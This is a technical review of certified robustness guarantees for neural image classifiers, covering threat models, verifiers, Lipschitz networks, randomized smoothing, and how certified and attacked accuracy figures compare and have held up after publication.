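# Do certified robustness guarantees for neural networks hold up after publication?

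## What a robustness certificate promises

A robustness certificate is a computed guarantee that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers developed certificates, mostly for image classifiers, in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of such inputs to two groups who worked independently in 2013 and 2014. Most of the defences that followed looked strong until someone found a better attack. A certificate can avoid this problem because its proof covers every change within the stated distance, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

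However, proofs can be wrong, and a certificate also depends on a program, computer arithmetic and a description of what the attacker can do. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) note that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic made some published verification programs give false guarantees, and that an attacker can exploit the error. Brau and colleagues point to exploitable flaws in the code of another certification method. Judging such findings requires knowing exactly what the certificate claimed.

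### The region a certificate covers

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Most papers use one of two measures of change to these numbers. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any single number. The threat model is the stated set of changes an attacker may make, and it usually contains every change whose norm is at most a limit, written ε (epsilon). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Changes within these limits should not alter an image's true label.

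The two limits allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 levels each. The l-infinity limit allows an attacker to shift every number by up to 8 levels. The l2 limit allows the attacker to shift a single number by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over 2 levels each. Shifting every number by 8 levels produces a change with an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit.

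For a classifier f, an input x and a limit ε, a certificate is the claim that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, together with the computation that supports it. The limit ε is called the certified radius. Any x′ within that radius that f classifies differently from x is a counterexample, and a single counterexample proves the certificate false. The claim does not depend on how an attacker searches or what the attacker knows, so it covers even a white-box attacker. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) use that term in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* for someone with full knowledge of the network's architecture and parameters.

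A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a trained network. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) borrows two terms from program analysis, "sound" and "complete", to describe how far a verifier can be relied on. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has a counterexample, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. An incomplete verifier can fail to certify inputs on which the network is robust, while an unsound one can issue false certificates. An "unknown" is therefore not evidence that an attack exists, though people sometimes read it that way.

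### A linear example

The true radius has a simple formula for a linear classifier but not for a deep network. For example, a linear classifier with two inputs might compute the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 and output "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative. At the point (1, 1), the score is 1, so the output is "yes".

If the attacker may move the point by a distance ε in l2, the score falls fastest in the direction (−3, −4). Such a step lowers the score by 5ε, since the weight vector (3, 4) has length 5. The answer therefore holds for every change shorter than 1/5, and a step of exactly 1/5 in that direction lands on (0.88, 0.84), where the score is zero. In l-infinity, the attacker may lower both coordinates by ε at once, which lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the radius is 1/7. In general, the radius is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the l2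 norm for an l2 attacker and the sum of absolute values for an l-infinity attacker.

So the same point has two correct radii, and a radius is meaningful only if its norm is stated. The l2 region is a disc and the l-infinity region is a square, and neither contains the other here. The disc includes (1, 0.81), which is outside the square, and the square's corners are about 0.202 from the centre, just outside the disc.

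A certificate also applies to only one input. At (1, 0.8) the same classifier has a score of 0.2 and an l2 radius of only 0.04. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes classical certification as pointwise because each certified input has its own local guarantee and the inputs between them have none. The certificate is specific to one function too. Suppose compressing the classifier changes the weight 4 to 3.7. The compressed copy gives (1, 1) a score of 0.7 and an l2 radius of about 0.147, so the original's radius of 1/5 does not hold for the copy.

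The calculation doesn't use the right answer for (1, 1). If that answer is "no", the certificate still holds and guarantees that the classifier stays wrong throughout the disc. Brau and colleagues make this point in their definitions: certification establishes that a prediction is stable, and establishing more would require some access to the truth. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that this matters for security because an adversarial example can have a certificate too. Suppose the classifier correctly answers "no" for the original input (0.82, 0.76), and an attacker moves that input a distance of 0.3 to (1, 1). The system correctly computes a radius of 1/5 around (1, 1), but the original lies outside that disc. If the defender knew that the attacker could move inputs by at most 1/5, the certificate would show that the classifier gives the original and received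 inputs the same label, but not that the label is correct.

### How the three main families compute a radius

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) sorts certified methods into relaxation-based methods, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing. Most verifiers rely on relaxation, which replaces an exact calculation with a cautious approximation.

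For each competing label, a verifier tries to bound how small the gap between the correct label's score and the competitor's can get anywhere in the region. If every gap stays above zero, no permitted change alters the answer. For networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, solving this problem exactly is NP-complete. All known algorithms for it take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

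Bound propagation avoids the exact problem by computing, layer by layer, limits on the values a network can take over a whole region of inputs. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, gives every input number the range from x − ε to x + ε and works out the resulting range of each unit in each layer. For the linear classifier, coordinates between 1 − ε and 1 + ε yield a lowest score of 3(1 − ε) + 4(1 − ε) − 6 = 1 − 7ε, which reproduces the radius of 1/7. In deeper networks the limits are looser, because interval arithmetic ignores which units move together. If two units always carry the same value, somewhere between −ε and ε, their difference is zero, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between −2ε and 2ε. The limits are still valid, but they are wider than necessary. Tighter methods bound each unit by sloping lines and keep some of these dependencies. Li and colleagues report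 that the tightest relaxation of this sort that treats units one at a time still usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does.

When the limits are inconclusive, a verifier can use branch-and-bound. It picks a ReLU unit whose input could have either sign and treats the two cases separately, one with the unit off and one with it on. The unit is linear in each case, so the verifier can compute tighter limits, and it splits more units if these are still inconclusive. Once it has split every undecided unit, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming finds the exact minimum. With n undecided units there may be 2ⁿ cases, so the cost can again be exponential. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with sloping-line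 bounds on graphics processors. In their survey, Li and colleagues estimate that complete verifiers can in practice handle roughly 100,000 units in networks trained with certification in mind, and 10,000 in others.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that early certified training minimised a sound upper limit on the worst-case error, whereas the best recent methods minimise an unsound mixture of that limit and the errors found by an attack. This does not weaken the certificates, because their validity depends only on the soundness of the verifier that examines the network after training.

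Lipschitz-bounded networks instead build the guarantee into the network's design. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The linear score above has a constant of 5 in l2 and 7 in l-infinity, and dividing the score by each constant gives the corresponding radius again. For a deep network, multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. Designers commonly build every layer with a constant of at most 1 so that this bound is known beforehand. Certifying an input then takes a single pass through the network. Without a bound on the constant, a large lead over the runner-up label does not prove that a prediction is robust. Brau and colleagues plot an ordinary network, a ResNet-56, whose lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image vanishes within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network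 in the same comparison has a certified radius of about 0.24.

Randomized smoothing can start from almost any classifier. It classifies many copies of an input, each with its own random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the l2 radius in standard use. It is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most frequent label and the runner-up under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For the linear classifier with σ = 0.2, the noise gives the score at (1, 1) a standard deviation of 5 × 0.2 = 1, so about 84.1% of the noisy copies are still classified as "yes". Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.159) is −1, so the radius is 0.1 × 2 = 1/5.

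In practice, the program estimates the two probabilities from a sample, takes a cautious limit for each, and accepts a small, chosen probability that the resulting certificate is false. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses, and report that each image requires thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network. They advocate the Lipschitz approach, and their objection to the rate is partly a matter of preference, since a user can lower it by taking more samples. The guarantee also covers only the vote and does not extend to the underlying network when someone runs it without noise.

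### From single inputs to a test set

Papers usually report certified accuracy rather than individual certificates. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at a given radius. It therefore requires predictions to be correct as well as stable, but correctness can be checked only on labeled data such as the test set.

The experimental counterpart is accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a given set of attacks. The quantity that everyone would like to know lies between the two. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network gives the right answer under every permitted change, and computing it exactly is in general out of reach. For one model, one set of test inputs and one threat model, the three must stand in this order:

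certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A sound method certifies an input only if it has no counterexample, so no attack can succeed on a certified input. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, a verifier certifies 550 of these, and attacks fail on 620. True robust accuracy then lies between 55% and 62%. The 70 images in between may be robust ones that the verifier could not certify, or vulnerable ones that the attacks missed. Croce and colleagues more often suspect the first explanation, since they think certified figures often underestimate robustness considerably, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind.

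If certified accuracy is higher than accuracy under attack on the same inputs, either at least one certified image has a counterexample or the attack went outside the permitted changes. Randomized smoothing is a narrow exception because its certificates carry a stated risk of error. With an error rate of 0.1% per input, up to ten false certificates in 10,000 would be within that risk. Some certificates can also be false even when certified accuracy is the lower of the two figures.

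AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), is the most widely used set of attacks. Its basic technique is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back into the permitted region if it has left. AutoAttack runs two versions of this technique, which measure error differently and adjust their step size automatically. A third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs and makes up to 5,000 queries. Each attack works on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Because the user sets no parameters, results from different laboratories are comparable. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still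 describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a "minimal test" and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. A network that classifies an image correctly under AutoAttack may still misclassify it under an attack designed for that network. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with random components from their leaderboard because randomness weakens standard attacks without necessarily making the model more robust. Smoothed classifiers are random in this way, so a high AutoAttack score is weaker evidence of robustness for them than for a deterministic network.

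### Four ways a guarantee can disappoint

Complaints about certificates tend to run together several quite different faults, and the linear classifier is simple enough to show each of them.

Sometimes the theorem is false, or someone applies it where it does not hold. For example, an author might divide the score at (1, 1) by 5 and report the result, 1/5, as an l-infinity radius. Lowering both coordinates by 0.15 stays within that radius but brings the score to −0.05, which disproves the guarantee. Better programming would not have prevented this error, and it casts doubt on every certificate that relies on the same rule.

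In other cases the theorem is true, but the program does not compute what the theorem requires. Brau and colleagues explain that the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant in l2, approaches the true value from below. A program that stops it too early divides by too small a number and reports too large a radius. If it estimated 4 when the constant is 5, it would report a radius of 1/4, and a step of 0.22 against the weights would refute the claim. Rounding errors inside a verifier and ordinary software bugs are failures of the same kind. The usual remedy is to correct the program and recompute the certificates, which may leave fewer of them.

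An assumption may also fail to hold in use. With the compressed copy that has the weight 3.7, the proof covers one function and the user runs another. An assumption also fails if an attacker altered the input before anyone certified it and the user took the certificate to apply to the original. In both cases, the certificate remains true of the function and input used in the calculation. Whether the program or the assumption is at fault can depend on what the publication stated, particularly about rounding, since a proof about exact real numbers may or may not come with a warning that the deployed network computes with inexact ones.

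Finally, a certificate can be true and still not cover an attack. An attacker who lowers the first coordinate by 0.4 changes the answer at (1, 1) without contradicting the certificate. With images, a small rotation or a shift of the whole image usually changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, and Cullen and colleagues say the common threat models are unlikely to cover either attack. Anderson and colleagues show a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which people read easily but networks have misclassified. Croce and colleagues write that robustness to changes that are small in a norm is necessary for security but not sufficient. Cullen and colleagues argue that present certificates may amount to "security theater" for users who take the word "guarantee" at face value.

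The proof or its output can be wrong only if the theorem is false or misapplied, or the program is faulty. A counterexample inside the certified region, on the exact function that the certificate covers, proves that one of these faults is present. Failing to find one proves much less, because a bad rule can produce true certificates. For example, mistakenly dividing by 5 in l-infinity would certify (1, 1) against changes of up to 0.1. No attack within that range would expose the mistake, because the true radius is 1/7, or about 0.14.

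## Certified accuracy compared with accuracy under attack

When an attacker may change every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies about 75% of test images correctly under attack. The best certified accuracy in a recent comparison at the same limit is about 40%. These figures come from different networks, and the gap between them comes mostly from how people build and train those networks, rather than from robustness that certificates miss. When researchers take both measurements on one network trained for certification, the results differ by about one percentage point at this limit, because of the limitations of verifiers and attacks.

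### Both measurements on one network

A benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University proposed for the 2026 verification competition provides such measurements for six image classifiers trained for certification. Kaulen ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or about 5%.

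One of the networks, which has seven layers, classifies 57.19% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At 8/255, α,β-CROWN certified 35.49% of the images and timed out on 1.34%. If it settled all the others, the true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. The published account suggests that it did, but doesn't state this outright. Kaulen sorted all 10,000 cases by running time into three classes below 1,000 seconds and a fourth for timeouts, with no class for crashes or inconclusive runs. A complete verifier that stops before its time limit has normally found a proof or a counterexample. If that holds here, the network misclassified 42.81% of the images before any change, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for another 20.36%.

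Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the same networks they certified, which gives a different kind of upper limit. Their training method, AD-CERT, trains a student network to give the same answers as an adversarially trained teacher network, even on attacked images. A loss term based on interval bounds keeps the student easy to verify. They compare AD-CERT with CC-DIST, an earlier method in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features instead of its answers. In the table, the upper limit is certified accuracy plus timeouts for the rows from Ladner and colleagues, and accuracy under AutoAttack for the rows from Melis and colleagues.

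| Images and l-infinity limit | Network | Certified (%) | Upper limit (%) | Difference (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer | 35.49 | 36.83 | 1.34 | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer, wide | 34.60 | 35.92 | 1.32 | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 35.60 | 36.46 | 0.86 | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-DIST | 34.55 | 35.69 | 1.14 | Melis and colleagues |
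| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer | 66.04 | 72.62 | 6.58 | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer, wide | 60.28 | 74.61 | 14.33 | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 65.20 | 68.38 | 3.18 | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 59.80 | 69.97 | 10.17 | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven-layer | 27.81 | 30.17 | 2.36 | Ladner and colleagues |
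| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven-layer, wide | 28.35 | 32.36 | 4.01 | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 27.68 | 30.68 | 3.00 | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 23.57 | 32.66 | 9.09 | Melis and colleagues |

At 8/255, every interval is narrower than 1.4 points, which leaves little doubt about how robust these networks are. All of this assumes that α,β-CROWN is sound, but the competition's organisers counted one of its answers in the main track as incorrect or unsupported.

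At the smaller perturbation limits, the intervals are sometimes too wide to show which of two networks is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one but a higher upper bound. The same is true of CC-DIST compared with AD-CERT. Ranking networks by certified accuracy therefore partly ranks them by how easy they are to verify.

The competition offers some indirect evidence about whether the images between the two limits are mostly robust or mostly vulnerable. Kaulen selected 60 cases from the six networks, favoring those on which α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of them and found counterexamples for 11. Kaulen also entered a deliberately basic program, SuperSimple, which runs projected gradient descent and then tries bound propagation without splitting any units. It proved none of the 60 cases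 but also found 11 counterexamples. Since SuperSimple matched the best verifier at finding counterexamples but did far worse at finding proofs, many undecided images may be robust but still lack a proof. This evidence is not conclusive, because both programs could have missed well-hidden counterexamples among the 22 cases that α,β-CROWN left open.

### Why bounds are loose

Interval bound propagation describes the possible values of each unit by a centre μ and a half-width r. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns them into

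new centre = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Taking absolute values discards the signs, and with them any cancellation between units, which is why even x − x comes out as a range of values instead of zero.

Suppose a network has one input, two of its units, u and v, both equal the change t in that input, and the score is 1 + 3u − 4v. Since u and v are equal, the score simplifies to 1 − t, and the network's answer holds for every change smaller than 1. For changes of up to ε, interval arithmetic treats u and v as if they could move in opposite directions and computes a lowest score of 1 − 3ε − 4ε = 1 − 7ε. It therefore certifies a radius of only 1/7, although the true radius is 1. Methods that bound units by sloping lines would find the true radius here because they would preserve the relationship between u and v. They lose similar information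 at ReLU units that could be either on or off, because they approximate each of those units separately.

Another benchmark in the competition shows how much of this slack branch-and-bound can remove. It has 200 CIFAR-100 cases, chosen after its proposers excluded every image that basic sloping-line bounds could certify. SuperSimple, which uses an optimised version of those bounds, proved none of the 200. α,β-CROWN proved 127 by also splitting units. Each program found 33 counterexamples, so nearly all the difference in their results came from the quality of their bounds.

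The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is far greater in networks trained without regard to verification. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues' teacher network reaches 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They report its certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten images are too few to establish this for a single network, since a true rate as high as about 26% could still plausibly produce no successes. However, the result was the same for all five teachers they tested, across three image datasets. The true robust accuracy of such a network could be almost anywhere between zero and 42%. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification is useful mainly when training aims at it from the start, and the teachers' results are consistent with that view.

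### Slack in smoothing certificates

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists small certified radii among the main weaknesses of randomized smoothing. The radii are small partly because the standard formula uses only the vote shares and the amount of noise. No formula using only those two inputs could guarantee a larger radius, because they don't rule out a linear classifier, for which the standard formula is exact. For other classifiers, the true radius can be much larger.

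Suppose a classifier with one input answers "yes" when the input is within σ of zero and "no" otherwise, and the smoothing noise has standard deviation σ. At zero, the classifier answers "yes" for about 68.3% of the noisy copies, and the formula gives a radius of 0.475σ. But an attacker has to move the input by about 0.93σ, nearly twice as far, to change the vote. Attacks that move the input by a distance between these two values all fail, although no certificate covers them.

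Attacks on smoothed classifiers can measure this slack only if they are strong. When an attack fails outside the certified radius, either the classifier is robust there or the attack was too weak. The noise makes weak attacks more likely, because a gradient-based attacker has to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and each copy requires another pass through the network. Averaging over too few copies gives the attacker a poor direction and makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, point out that attackers have often defeated uncertified randomized defences by averaging over the defences' internal noise.

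The comparison also requires both measurements to use the same norm. Dhar and colleagues set out to narrow the gap between l2 certificates and accuracy under l-infinity attacks, but the difference between these two figures does not measure slack. An l2 certificate with a radius above about 1.74 also covers every l-infinity change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image. With σ = 0.5, Dhar and colleagues report certified accuracies of 23.4% at an l2 radius of 1.5 and 12.5% at a radius of 2. At face value, these certificates protect between 12.5% and 23.4% of the images against such changes. Networks trained and verified directly for l-infinity reach about 35%.

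### The best network of each kind

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 robust models from RobustBench, including 98 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Those 98 average 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust, a very large network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has 93.6% accuracy on unchanged images and 75.28% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different WideResNet-94-16 network first, perhaps because the leaderboard had changed or the ranking used a different figure.

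*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports a higher score, 76.63%, that is not on the leaderboard. The network has random components and was trained without adversarial examples. The evaluation used a version of AutoAttack for random defences, which averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. The network's designers produced this figure themselves, so it deserves less weight than a result that outsiders have tried to lower.

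The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at 8/255 is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network designed for l-infinity perturbations. SortNet classifies 54.84% of unchanged images correctly. The best ReLU network in their comparison, an AD-CERT student, has a certified accuracy of 35.84%.

The RobustBench leader's accuracy under attack exceeds the student's certified accuracy by 39.44 points. In accuracy under attack, the leader is 33.29 points ahead of the teacher, which is also adversarially trained but has only seven layers. The teacher is 5.30 points ahead of the student, which has the same design but was trained for certification. Only the remaining 0.85 points come from images that the student classifies correctly under AutoAttack but without a proof of robustness.

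A larger certified network would not necessarily close the gap. Melis and colleagues note that the error in interval bounds grows with depth, which makes it hard for certified training to benefit from networks as large as the best adversarially trained ones. Greater width didn't help either in Kaulen's networks at 8/255, where the wide version had slightly lower certified accuracy than the standard one. Some of the 33 points may therefore be an indirect effect of requiring a proof, which limits how much certified networks gain from size.

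### Why training for provability costs accuracy

Adversarial training minimises the errors that an attack finds, while interval-based training minimises an upper limit on the errors that could occur. Because this limit is loose, interval-based training also penalises the network for outputs it can never produce. In the example with the score 1 + 3u − 4v, the real worst case is 1 − ε, but interval-based training uses 1 − 7ε. Training can close this gap harmlessly by replacing the two units with a single one of weight −1, but it can also shrink the weights. In a real network, many useful features depend on differences between units, so shrinking those weights makes the network less accurate.

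In experiments by Melis and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the adversarially trained teacher classifies 88.67% of unchanged images correctly. A network trained only on interval bounds classifies 67.49% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 55.99%. The AD-CERT student, whose training mixes the two approaches, reaches 79.21% accuracy on unchanged images and 65.08% certified accuracy. Both figures are higher than with interval bounds alone, so raising certified accuracy does not always lower accuracy on unchanged images.

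Using tighter bounds during training consistently gives worse results. One explanation, cited by Melis and colleagues, is that tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise. Interval training also pushes the network towards weights for which interval bounds are relatively tight, which partly offsets their looseness.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unchanged images, though by less. Bunzel finds that the RobustBench leader is 5.90 points less accurate than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model. The models for this limit are on average 7.59 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The AD-CERT student at 8/255 is 19.86 points less accurate than its teacher, which had already lost accuracy through adversarial training.

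### Whether certified training helps against attacks

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) identifies exceptions to what it describes as the common view, that certified training is also a poor defence against attacks because it gives up accuracy. Work from 2018 found that interval-based training could beat adversarial training under attack on fairly shallow networks. This happened on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at limits of 0.3 and 0.4, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with long training.

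A recent family of methods makes the choice adjustable. In one of them, MTL-IBP, which Kaulen used for his six networks, training minimises

(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (interval bound on the loss),

where α sets the weight of the bound. Researchers usually choose α to maximise certified accuracy. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* reports that networks published with that aim do worse under attack than networks for which the authors chose α with attacks in mind. Poor results under attack may therefore reflect the choice of α more than the method.

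Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As they lowered it, accuracy on unchanged images and under AutoAttack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The best setting for certified accuracy is therefore not the best for accuracy under attack. At the settings they chose for certification, the students' accuracy under AutoAttack was between 2.02 and 5.30 points lower than their teachers' on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. On MNIST at 0.3, the student did better than its teacher, with 94.64% against 93.83%.

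Adversarial examples can also improve certificates. According to Dhar and colleagues, Salman and colleagues enlarged smoothing certificates in 2019 by training the underlying classifier on adversarial examples.

### How published scores have held up

Accuracy under attack falls whenever someone finds a better attack. The best-known re-evaluations used adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes three of these re-evaluations. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which adaptive attacks could get around. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke them all with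 similar methods.

A defence obfuscates gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose someone modifies a linear classifier so that it outputs +1 for every positive score and −1 for every negative one. Its answers and its true radius stay the same. But the output no longer changes when the input moves a little, so its gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attack fails at any perturbation limit, and the classifier appears perfectly robust. An attacker who knows about the modification can use the gradient of the original score instead.

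When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they ran the same attacks on more than 50 published models, without tailoring them to each one. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. This approach covers many more models than an adaptive study can, but tests each one less closely.

Smaller choices also affect the score. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists common causes of overestimates of robustness, including too few attack steps, unsuitable step sizes and too narrow a range of attacks. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used 40 attack steps instead of the default 100 and tested only 2,500 images, a quarter of the total. The paper acknowledges that some borderline images survive as a result. The smaller sample also adds a sampling error of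 up to about two points in either direction.

Cullen and colleagues describe the history as a cycle in which researchers design each defence to counter particular attacks, then develop new attacks to counter the defence. Researchers are still re-evaluating defences. *Keep It Real* (2025), a paper on attacks against defences that compress images, cites a February 2025 re-evaluation of a defence named Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

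Adversarial training is the main exception. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says that it remains robust in experiments, although it scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other threat models. Most of the leaders on RobustBench use it, so their scores are more credible than those of the defences that Athalye and Tramèr broke, but they have no proven lower bound against better attacks. The AD-CERT network in the table has one. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 36.46%, and if the verifier is sound, no future attack within that limit can bring it below 35.60%.

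Later work on certified training has tended to revise scores upwards. Melis and colleagues took their figures for earlier methods from CTBench, which retrained networks with those methods in a common setup and generally obtained higher certified accuracies than the original papers. This shows that the methods could produce better networks than the original ones, but it does not test whether the original certificates were true.

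### How a loose bound hides an error

Attacking certified images is the natural way to test certificates, but it is less likely to reveal errors when the verifier's bounds are loose. Suppose a programming error makes a verifier ignore v in the score 1 + 3u − 4v, so that it computes a lowest score of 1 − 3ε and certifies every change smaller than 1/3. A correct interval calculation would certify only changes smaller than 1/7. But u and v are equal in this network and the true radius is 1, so no attack within 1/3 can succeed. Testing the verifier at a limit of 1.1, where there is a known counterexample, would not reveal the error either, because the faulty program computes a lowest score of −2.3 and correctly declines to certify.

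The same program fails on a network in which u and v carry the changes in two separate inputs. It still certifies a radius of 1/3, but the correct radius is 1/7. Lowering the first input by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 is a counterexample, since it gives a score of 1 − 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.4. The program made the same error on the first network, but it went unnoticed there only because of the slack.

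Slack of this kind acts as an accidental safety margin against errors in the verifier. Li and colleagues estimate that even the tightest relaxation that treats units separately usually understates the radius by a factor of at least 1.5, so an error that enlarged every such radius by 40% would usually produce no false certificates. If someone later adds tighter bounds to the same verifier, the margin shrinks, and an error that had been harmless can begin to produce false guarantees. Networks trained to have tight bounds also leave less slack to hide errors, so they are better than ordinary networks for testing a verifier.

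A false certificate can also survive because the attack is too weak to find the counterexample. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image network, makes this more likely by design. Its proposers removed every image for which projected gradient descent found an adversarial example using 100 steps and 1,000 random starts. They acknowledge that the remaining images may not reveal unsound verifiers, since a program that certified everything might contradict no known counterexample. The CIFAR-100 benchmark deliberately keeps some images with adversarial examples, about 18% of the total. SoundnessBench, another benchmark in the competition, includes cases with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding.

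Comparing total scores is an even weaker test than attacking individual images. Suppose a verifier certifies 500 images, 20 of them falsely, and AutoAttack breaks all 20. If 30 images without certificates also survive the attack, the total that survive is 480 + 30 = 510. Certified accuracy is still lower than accuracy under attack, as it would be if every certificate were valid, so comparing the totals doesn't reveal the 20 false certificates.

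## Smoothing proofs that fail when the noise or the vote changes

In two well-documented cases, papers on randomized smoothing applied a correct theorem where it does not hold. The 2019 theorem behind the method's certificates assumes that the noise and the way of counting votes stay the same as the input moves. Several papers let the noise level vary from input to input, and a more recent one counted only some of the votes. All of them kept the original formula for the radius, so their certificates can cover regions that contain counterexamples.

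### The smoothing theorem and its proof

The standard l2 radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), comes from a theorem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The theorem holds for any base classifier, the function that labels the noisy copies. It still holds if p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of every other label. With only two labels, p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p₁). For example, p₁ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 give a radius of 0.64.

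The proof uses the set of all noisy inputs that f labels A. When an attacker moves the input x by δ, f does not change, so the set stays the same and only the centre of the noise moves. The proof must therefore establish how small the set's probability can be under a Gaussian centred at x + δ, given that it is p₁ under the same Gaussian centred at x.

The probability drops most if the set consists of points that are much likelier under the first Gaussian than under the second. The ratio of the two likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, the worst set is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, this set has probability

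Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Similarly, the probability of a competing label can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + ‖δ‖/σ). This upper bound equals the lower bound on A's probability when ‖δ‖ = R, so A remains the most probable label whenever ‖δ‖ < R.

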